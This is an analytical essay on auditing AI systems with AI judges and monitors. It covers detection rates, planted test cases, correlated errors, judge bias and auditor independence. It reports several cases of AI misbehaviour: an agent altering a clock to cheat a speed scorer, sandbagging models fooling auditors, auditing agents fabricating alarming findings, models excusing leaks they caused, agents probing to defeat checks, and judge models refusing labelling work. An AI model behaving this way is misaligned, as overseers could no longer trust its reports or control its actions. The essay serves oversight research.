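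In one of the surprising misses, an agent that had to make a program run faster instead altered the clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the transcript a 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. A programmer who read the line of code would have spotted the trick, because the agent had left a comment explaining it.

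The sandbagging figure is the less reliable of the two because METR's prompted examples are often obvious. Real sandbagging might look like the work of a weaker model, as it did with Cedar, the model that fooled the British auditors. The AI Security Institute tried prompting its sandbagging models to admit what they were doing, but this didn't reliably distinguish them from honest models. Taylor and colleagues add that a real sandbagger might not represent itself as sandbagging. A judge that catches 80% of the sandbagging in MALT could therefore catch a much smaller share in an audit.

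The labels used to test the judges have limits too. METR estimates that about 6% of the 8,229 transcripts it presumed harmless without a full review are mislabeled. Even a perfect judge would appear to have a 6% false alarm rate on those transcripts, so METR measured false alarms only on the transcripts it had reviewed. It had found the natural reward hacking through odd scores, keyword searches and some AI classification, followed by human review. Any cheating that got past all of these isn't in the dataset, so the dataset can't be used to measure whether judges would catch it.

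### Most flags are false when bad behaviour is rare

Suppose an auditor has 100,000 transcripts, of which 1% are bad, and a judge that flags 98% of bad transcripts and 5% of good ones. The judge catches 980 of the 1,000 bad transcripts and misses 20. It also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 good ones, so only about one in six flagged transcripts is actually bad.

The detection and false alarm rates are the same in every row below. Only the share of bad transcripts changes.

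| Bad transcripts in 100,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,800 | 200 | 4,500 | about two in three |
| 1,000 | 980 | 20 | 4,950 | about one in six |
| 100 | 98 | 2 | 4,995 | about one in 52 |
| 10 | about 10 | about 0 | about 5,000 | about one in 500 |

OpenTools reports a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches from Hall and Thompson's work. A judge with these error rates would produce that ratio if about 3% of the transcripts were bad.

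The judge still saves a lot of work. At five minutes per transcript, a person would need about four working years to read all 100,000 but only about three months to read the 5,930 flagged ones. But a reader who has dismissed five flags in a row may dismiss the sixth too quickly.

An auditor can sometimes use a judge to estimate how common bad behaviour is without reading any of the transcripts it flags. If *F* is the share of transcripts flagged, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of bad transcripts is (*F* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*). In the example, the judge flags 5.93%, so the estimate is (0.0593 − 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.05), or 1%, which matches the true share.

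But the formula needs an accurate false alarm rate for the transcripts being audited. If the auditor assumes that the judge flags 5% of good transcripts when it really flags 6%, she will estimate that about 2% of transcripts are bad when the true figure is 1%. When the true figure is 10%, the same mistake raises her estimate only to 11%. The method therefore works well for common behaviour but is poor for rare behaviour unless people also read a sample of the flagged transcripts.

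### Rereading what the tool cleared

The judge's 20 misses are among the 94,070 transcripts it cleared. Suppose the auditor picks 300 of those at random, reads them carefully and finds nothing wrong. By the 3/*n* rule, up to about 1% of the cleared transcripts, or about 940, could still be bad. That is nearly as many as the judge caught, so the auditor can't tell from this check whether the judge misses 2% of bad transcripts or almost half.

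To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20, she would have to reread about 14,000 transcripts. At five minutes each, that would take seven months of full-time work, and the transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in would take far longer to read.

METR found that its judges' scores often didn't reflect their uncertainty. The judges rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, so she can't count on saving time by rereading only the cleared transcripts with the highest scores. The transcript with the altered clock would have been ranked at the bottom.

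An auditor can measure misses with far fewer transcripts by planting test cases. If she adds 150 bad transcripts and the judge catches them all, she can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 2% of cases like those. She needs 150 transcripts instead of 14,000 because she already knows that every planted one is bad. However, the result applies only to cases similar to the planted ones, so a low miss rate on crude cheating is weak evidence that the judge would catch careful sabotage.

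Auditors might make planted cases more realistic by taking them from real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* analyses 8,600 real coding transcripts, partly because a model can't behave differently for a test when it isn't being tested. But real transcripts come without labels, so somebody has to search for the bad ones and may miss the same cases the tool misses.

A test set also needs plenty of harmless cases. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained auditing agents on targets with planted behaviours. When they first rewarded the agents for transcripts that looked concerning or for reports that identified the planted behaviour, the agents learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same target worked better, but Rosu and Wang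 still had to mix in harmless targets to keep false alarms low. In the best version, harmless targets made up half of each training batch.

The resulting agent, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, matched the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 on an overall score for audit quality, false alarms and realism. This is encouraging for training on planted cases. It also shows why an auditor should withhold some cases from whoever trains the tool, because an agent can learn to score well without learning to investigate.

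### When two tools make the same mistake

An obvious way to reduce misses is to have two tools read everything and flag whatever either one flags. If each misses 10% of bad transcripts and their errors are independent, both miss the same transcript only 1% of the time. But if the correlation between their errors is *r*, the joint miss rate is

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*),

where *m* is the miss rate of each tool. With *m* at 0.1 and *r* at 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 bad transcripts, the pair misses 55 instead of 10.

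Correlation between the tools' errors can also hide how many bad transcripts both missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. An auditor could use the same method with two tools. Suppose there are 1,000 bad transcripts and each tool finds 900. If the errors are independent, the tools have 810 finds in common, and she correctly estimates the total as 900 × 900 / 810 = 1,000. Together the tools have found 990, so she concludes that about 10 are missing. If the correlation is 0.5, the overlap rises to 855, which lowers her estimate to about 947. The tools have found 945, so she thinks they missed about two when they missed 55.

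Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because two accurate models agree a lot by chance. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so they match on 82% of questions. Their measure builds on an older one that asks how much of the remaining agreement the models achieve:

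(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models match on 91% of questions, the result is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5, the same correlation as in the two-tool example. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

The researchers then sorted 130 models into five groups by ability and compared models from different developers within each group. Mistakes were more alike among the more capable models. Harder questions were not the main reason, and switching to a different type of network didn't seem to be enough to prevent it. If the trend holds, using tools from different developers will protect auditors less as the tools improve.

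The evidence comes from old models answering multiple-choice questions. Auditing is quite different from picking one of several answers, and nobody has published comparable figures for auditing tools. An auditor can measure the overlap herself by giving both tools the same planted cases and counting the ones both miss.

A second developer's tool is still worth having, because it cuts the miss rate from 10% to 5.5%. But it adds false alarms. If each tool flags 5% of good transcripts and these errors also have a correlation of 0.5, together they flag about 7.4%, or some 2,400 more false alarms among 99,000 good transcripts than one tool would raise alone.

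### Judges that favour models like themselves

The similarity between models also affects how they grade each other. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models grade other models' free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges graded models more generously when those models made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for the graded models' accuracy.

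*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text and found that every one showed some preference for its own output. In nine of the twelve pairings among Qwen-based models, the judge also showed a preference for the other model's output. This matters for audits because a developer's most convenient tool for auditing a new model is often its previous model.

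But much of the apparent favouritism may be guesswork. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge's preference for its own answer is unjustified only when that answer is worse. This tends to happen on questions that are hard for the judge, so its verdict on them may also be close to a guess. To separate the two explanations, they replaced the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model and checked whether the judge still preferred it to the better answer.

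Across reproductions of four earlier studies, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half the results lost statistical significance. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had given its own inferior answers an average 39.1% chance of being the better ones. After Roytburg and colleagues subtracted the figure for other models' bad answers, 6.8 percentage points remained. For Gemma-2-9B, 22.9 of 43.5 points remained, so some models do have the bias.

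For an auditor, a judge that errs on hard questions may be as bad as a biased one, since both pass bad work. But switching to another developer's model should help with self-preference, while it won't help with hard questions if the new judge is also unreliable on them. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether a model can faithfully audit another model from the same company.

### The same tool in a different set-up

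An auditing agent's results also depend on how people configure it. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, ran Petri on coding tasks using two models as auditors and two as targets, with 20 audits for nearly every combination. Three judge models scored the transcripts from 1 to 10 for how strongly the target showed the behaviour in question.

In some audits, the auditing agent could look through a real codebase for inspiration. Other researchers had found that this made scenarios more realistic. When Grok 4.5 audited another copy of itself, access to the codebase lowered the target's average score for reward hacking from 4.8 to 1.3. In other audits, the agent could read transcripts of the target taking a related test. When GPT-5.6 Sol audited Grok 4.5, reading the transcripts raised the average score from 1.7 to 6.1. Across all versions of the audit with Grok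 4.5 as the target, its average score ranged from 1.3 to 9.1.

The transcripts seem to have contributed little. Giving the auditing agent only the abstract of the paper that introduced the related test produced most of the increase, perhaps because the abstract suggested ways to tempt the target. When Slater and colleagues described reward hacking differently, the transcripts no longer raised the scores. The transcripts also had no consistent effect on sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests.

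Nobody knows which of these scores is closest to the truth. The codebase may have made the auditing agent less inventive, in which case the low score reflects a weaker audit. Or the target may cheat less when the work looks real, in which case the low score better reflects its behaviour in use. An auditor who had run only one version would not have known that the score differed between versions.

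The judges were another source of variation. Agreement among the three about the target's behaviour ranged from 0.63 to 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Slater and colleagues used no human judges, so we can't tell from the experiment which judge came closest to a careful person's reading.

Some models refused to do the work. Slater and colleagues replaced their first judge, Claude Sonnet 5, because it refused so often. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to label the transcripts in Hall and Thompson's test, although a different prompt might have persuaded them. Published error rates therefore describe only the models that did the task. OpenAI's system also refused some of Slater and colleagues' requests to GPT-5.6 Sol as possible cybersecurity risks. If a tool won't read material about hacking, auditors lose its help where they may need it most.

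An error rate therefore applies only to a particular model with a particular prompt, auditing a particular kind of target. If the developer updates the tool or the auditor rewrites the prompt, the auditor has to measure the error rate again. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditing models in a pilot before running the main audit. This adds to the cost, but it shows how much the result depends on the choice of model.

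### When the tool behaves differently in real use

Even a well-measured tool can perform worse in use than in testing because the test leaves out some feature of the real job. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate computer code, including code they had just written. A model that saw the code in a fresh conversation had a 99% chance of rating a randomly chosen working patch above a broken one. The chance fell to 89% when the model wrote and rated the code in the same reply, mainly because it gave broken code higher ratings.

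The bias was strongest when the code appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier work and the model really had written it. In one experiment, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction. Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when it had leaked them itself.

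Developers often test monitors on fixed examples written by other models or people, and such tests would mostly miss this bias. The models in the experiment did not need to be deceptive for the bias to appear. Auditors can avoid it by having a tool's work checked in a new conversation, but they know to do this only because Khullar and colleagues happened to look for the bias.

Adding more planted cases doesn't help with a tool that deliberately lies, so measurement can't remove this part of the trust dilemma. Suppose two tools both catch 98% of the cases they recognise as tests, but one of them would hide the danger of a dangerous target in a real audit. The two tools would have identical records after 150 planted cases, and still would after 150,000.

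An auditor can at least check whether her planted cases are easy to recognise. She can train a simple program to tell them from real transcripts, and make them more realistic if it succeeds. If it fails, she can be only mildly reassured, because a more capable tool may detect differences that the program missed.

The targets can change their behaviour too. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) studies this with an economic model of law enforcement. In the standard version, a penalty deters misconduct if its size multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain. With one audit per 1,000 actions, the penalty has to be more than 1,000 times the gain. People can't pay unlimited fines, but a developer writes an AI agent's training objective and can make the penalty as large as it likes, so rare audits could be enough.

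This works only if the evidence survives the agent's attempts to conceal it and the agent can't learn in advance which actions the auditor will examine. If an agent can erase the evidence completely, the auditor finds nothing and the size of the penalty doesn't matter. Gans and Holden suggest other remedies for that case, such as making concealment harder or giving agents credit for stopping. Logs that the agent can't alter would make concealment harder.

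They also find that stronger auditing leaves the remaining violations better hidden. A miss rate measured on old transcripts may therefore be too low once the targets know about the tool. The theory assumes that agents understand and respond to incentives, which may not be true of every model. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did look for ways to defeat a check they only imagined.

### Where experts should spend their time

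Experts can read only a small part of the material, so the choice of what they read matters. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, studied this problem in mathematics, where AI systems propose many solutions and few are right. Wrongly rejecting a valid solution could lose a discovery, so they first set a limit on how often this happened, such as 5%. They then tried to reject as many invalid solutions as possible before experts saw any.

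Asking the same model to vote repeatedly helped only up to a point. Nie and colleagues did better by splitting the work into two stages. The first examines the solution as a whole and in progressively smaller pieces, and lists possible errors. The second decides whether each alleged error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. With one small model, this raised the share of invalid solutions rejected on a set of research-level problems from 35.9% with voting to 58.0%. On average, the method cut the number of invalid solutions that people had to review by 46%, and by 57% after the researchers trained the second stage.

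An auditor has the opposite priority, since her worst mistake is to clear a bad transcript. She would first set a limit on misses and then reduce false alarms. If a similar method removed 46% of the 4,950 false alarms in the earlier example and kept all 980 real catches, more than a quarter of the remaining flags would be real. It is unknown whether the method would work that well on transcripts. The experiments used problems with known answers, and Nie and colleagues used those answers to help choose the rejection threshold. The method has also been applied to new work, and it found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it reviewed.

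Experts could also concentrate on cases where tools from different developers disagree. In the example with two tools that each miss 10% of 1,000 bad transcripts, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, exactly one tool catches 90 of them, and an expert can settle those by reading them. But no amount of time spent on the disagreements or the flags will reveal the 55 that both tools miss.

An expert can find those 55 only by reading some of the transcripts that both tools cleared, chosen at random so that neither the tools nor the targets can predict the selection. If each tool has a 5% false alarm rate, with the same correlation, about 92,000 transcripts pass both tools. The expert would have to read about 5,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 55.

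## Whether an auditor who relies on AI tools stays independent and accountable

The strongest AI models belong to the companies that most need auditing. An auditor who wants the best available model to read her transcripts usually has to get it from the company she is auditing or from one of its competitors. Either way, her report depends partly on a product whose maker has a stake in her conclusions.

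In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI supplied the model that did most of the reading, $400,000 in credits to run it, and high rate limits. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the attack. There is no evidence that OpenAI altered the model to protect itself, and the company twice invited the investigators back to see more data. But OpenAI could have withdrawn the credits or lowered the limits at any time. Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the investigators themselves warned that relying on AI could weaken the investigation.

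METR runs on donations and takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are worth cash and are the main product these companies sell, so an evaluator that accepts millions of dollars' worth of them is not independent. Gyges was writing about METR's work at Anthropic, but METR accepted OpenAI's credits under the same policy.

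The credits are less like cash than Gyges suggests, at least in the OpenAI case, because METR used them to read OpenAI's transcripts. The objection is stronger for tokens that support METR's other research, since a critical report might put that support at risk. Even if METR had paid full price, OpenAI would still have run the model and controlled how fast the investigators could use it.

Gyges also raises objections unrelated to tools. METR has only about 35 employees, some have close social ties to staff at AI companies (as METR discloses), and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

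The investigators also knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. METR says this pressure affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. OpenAI let them publish only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while their private report to the company had more than a hundred. A tool from another supplier would not have relieved this pressure, because the investigators still needed the company's permission to investigate.

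In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR probably meets this standard if depending on the company "operationally" means being unable to survive without it, but many AI-assisted audits would fail if it means being unable to do the audit without the company's tools.

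Readers of an audit report may be unable to check either the auditor or her tools. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose when they depended on redacted material, so readers know which ones they cannot check for themselves. Anthropic had more power over an earlier review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It could have vetoed publication of that review, but it redacted nothing.

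### Other places to get the tools

A competitor has no reason to protect the company under audit, and using its model as the judge also reduces the risk that the judge will favour a closely related model. The main drawback is confidentiality. Since OpenAI limited even the excerpts that METR could publish, it is unlikely to agree to send full transcripts to a competitor's servers. The competitor could install its model on OpenAI's computers instead, but it would then have to trust OpenAI with the weights.

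A competitor might also benefit from a damaging report. But a tool that is too harsh is usually safer for an auditor than one that is too lenient, because she can check a false alarm more easily than she can find a problem the tool missed.

An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, avoids much of this. The auditor can run it inside the company's building so that the transcripts never leave. Nobody can change it halfway through the audit, so an unannounced update won't invalidate any error rate she has measured on similar material. But open-weight models generally trail the best closed ones, so the model she is auditing is more likely to outmatch her tool. The open-weight model's developer also has interests of its own, and she can't rule out a planted flaw even with access to the weights.

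Governments could pay for the computing. OpenAI's highest limit let the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute. Suppose a rented server handles 50,000 tokens a second and costs $20 an hour. Matching OpenAI's limit would take about 133 servers and cost roughly $380,000 for six days, which is a small sum for a government but a large one for most non-profit auditors. Over a month, about 27 servers could do the same work for the same total cost. The auditor would still need a model to run on them and would depend on the government for her budget.

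A cheaper compromise is to let the company's model do most of the reading and have an open-weight model reread a random sample on site. If the company's model left out something important in 5% of transcripts, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one of those transcripts, though the second model would still have to notice the omission. This could expose a general slant, but it would probably miss a single well-placed omission.

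### Whether using the tools wears down the auditor's skill

An auditor with full control of her tools could still lose the ability to judge their work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They focus mainly on people who use AI agents and approve their actions, but auditors who read AI-written reports face many of the same difficulties.

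Their argument builds on an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, but must still step in when something unusual happens. AI agents also produce more than a person can follow and keep asking for approval, so people start to approve out of habit. If developers train on those approvals as a sign of good work, their next agents may learn to write plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. An auditing tool trained on auditors' ratings could develop the same fault.

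*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar decline, which it calls oversight saturation, and warns that the decline can set in long before a failure reveals it.

The evidence is strongest for people relying too much on AI tools while using them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people accepted wrong suggestions from automated systems and were more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they saw it before forming their own. Consistent with this, the students submitted nearly all of their AI-drafted reports on a shopping chatbot unchanged.

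The evidence that people lose skills over time is weaker. One cited study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but it is hard to infer from this whether an auditor would overlook a forged command in a transcript. Much of the evidence on coding agents comes from interviews and personal accounts. Developers have described assuming that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they also set limits in advance and planned the work with the agent. Such interviews show that oversight involves more than approving what an agent does, but they can't show whether the developers had become worse at it.

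Medicine provides a more direct measurement of skill loss. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI before and after the centres began using it for other patients. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the drop. It is unknown whether people who use AI tools to audit AI lose skill in the same way.

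People entering the profession now may be at greater risk because they might never learn to audit without AI. The Hugging Face investigators recognized that approval from "the board" was no excuse because they had read many of the board's messages themselves. A new auditor who had only ever read summaries might have accepted it as one.

Defenders of auditing tools reply that designers can build them so that the auditor still makes her own judgments, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest several ways. The auditor could record her own verdict before seeing the tool's. Her employer could plant known errors in the tool's reports and give her a break or more training if she missed them. Ten planted errors would be a fairly demanding test, because someone who notices only half of errors would have about a one in a thousand chance of catching all ten. She could also do some cases entirely without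 AI to stay in practice.

Auditors are in some ways better placed than the users Mitchell and colleagues describe. A user who rejects an agent's work delays her own, whereas an auditor's job is to find faults. The auditor also usually examines a finished record, so she can stop and reread a passage without holding up a running agent.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better tools will solve the problem, but they point out that explanations can be wrong or can anchor a person's judgement, and that no interface prevents fatigue at the end of a long session. Employers also have to schedule breaks, rotate staff and stop rewarding people for the volume they approve. These measures have drawbacks, since users may prefer systems that let them rely on AI too much, and tracking how carefully people review is a form of workplace surveillance. Several of the proposals draw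 on earlier experiments, but Mitchell and colleagues did not test the full set together, or any part of it on auditors.

Limited time also makes it hard for auditors to maintain their skills by working without AI. An auditor with five days of access who spends one of them this way has four left for AI-assisted work. If the company sets the deadline, she may skip this practice to finish on time.

### What the audit laws of 2026 cover

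California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Three US states passed relevant laws in 2026, which the Transparency Coalition summarises in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition is a campaign group that supports such audits and advised lawmakers on some of the bills.

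| State | Law | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | SB 315 | Requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, with rules on access, keeping records and publishing results |
| California | SB 813 | Directs a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors |
| California | AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit |
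| Virginia | HB 797 | Directs a state commission to study the licensing of auditors and recommend legislation |

The coalition's summary covers who may audit and what they may see, but it mentions no rule about AI tools and does not explain who must sign an audit. Suppose a registered firm in California assigns one person to an audit, and an AI agent built by the audited company reads 99% of the material. The register would list the firm, but someone reading the audit report might have no way to learn who or what had reviewed the material. California's working groups could fix this by requiring auditors to disclose their tools.

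The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and the people responsible must be able to guard against automation bias and disregard the system's output. But the act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring, not auditing other AI systems, so the requirement generally wouldn't cover an auditor's own tools.

Other commitments are voluntary. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge protects an evaluator less than a legal guarantee of access would, because the company can still choose which evaluators to admit and on what terms.

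Legal authority would not give auditors reliable methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group, says in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Cotra (2026), one of the Hugging Face investigators, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, and points out that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. An auditor can use an AI tool to read transcripts faster, but not to determine what level of risk should count as a pass.

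### How accountants rely on other people's work

Supporters of mandatory audits often compare AI auditors to accounting firms, which can lose their business if they sign a false report. Transparency Coalition gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which collapsed because it signed off on Enron's books.

Accountants also have rules for relying on work they can't do themselves. To check the value of a mine or a pension fund, an accountant may need a geologist or an actuary. The international auditing standard ISA 620 requires her to evaluate the expert's competence and objectivity, then consider whether the expert's methods, assumptions and conclusions are reasonable. She remains solely responsible for the audit opinion. In the EU, the lead auditor signs the report personally. In the US, the firm signs, and a public filing names the partner in charge.

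Similar principles apply to software. US rules adopted in 2024 cover technology-assisted analysis, such as using a program to search all of a company's sales for unusual entries. If the program picks out 400 entries, the accountant has to investigate whether they point to errors in the accounts. She also has to assess whether the electronic records she feeds into the program are reliable.

Under rules like these, an auditor using GPT-5.6 Sol at OpenAI would have to justify choosing that model. She could cite its error rate on planted cases as evidence of its competence. Its objectivity would be much harder to defend, because the model would itself be among the systems under suspicion.

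METR compares more favorably with accountants on money. Accountants take fees from the companies they audit, which METR refuses to do, and the law manages this conflict of interest by forbidding certain other ties, such as owning the client's shares. By that standard, free credits would not automatically disqualify an AI auditor, but someone would have to limit the credits and check that the auditor stayed within those limits.

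The comparison with an actuary fails when the tool makes a mistake. A court can question an actuary under oath, and a professional body can expel one who was careless or dishonest. An AI model has no professional licence that can be revoked, and its explanation of a verdict may be unreliable. However, an auditor can test the model in ways an actuary would not tolerate, such as giving it the same transcript a hundred times or changing one line to see whether the verdict changes. She can therefore treat the model more like a measuring instrument than an expert witness.

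Only people and companies can be accountable for an AI auditing tool. The auditor can answer for choosing it, testing it and reporting its limits, and the developer can answer for making false claims about its accuracy or changing it without notice. But if the developer is also the company being audited, a fine for supplying a faulty tool might cost it less than a critical audit report would have.

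It is also hard to hold an auditor responsible for conclusions she couldn't check. A rule that held her responsible anyway might lead her to sign and hope the conclusions are right, or to refuse the work. Accountants who can't get enough evidence can instead qualify their opinion, approving the accounts except for a stated part, or decline to give one.

An auditor of AI systems could likewise vouch for the findings she had confirmed herself, give the tool's measured miss rate for the transcripts that only it had read, and decline to give an opinion on whether the audited model had hidden aims. METR came close to this in the Hugging Face report by naming the model that did the analysis, describing its known errors and warning where it could have misled the investigators if it was deceptive. Lawmakers could require such disclosures in every AI-assisted audit, but they would still have to decide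 whether a developer may release a model when its auditor has declined to give an opinion.
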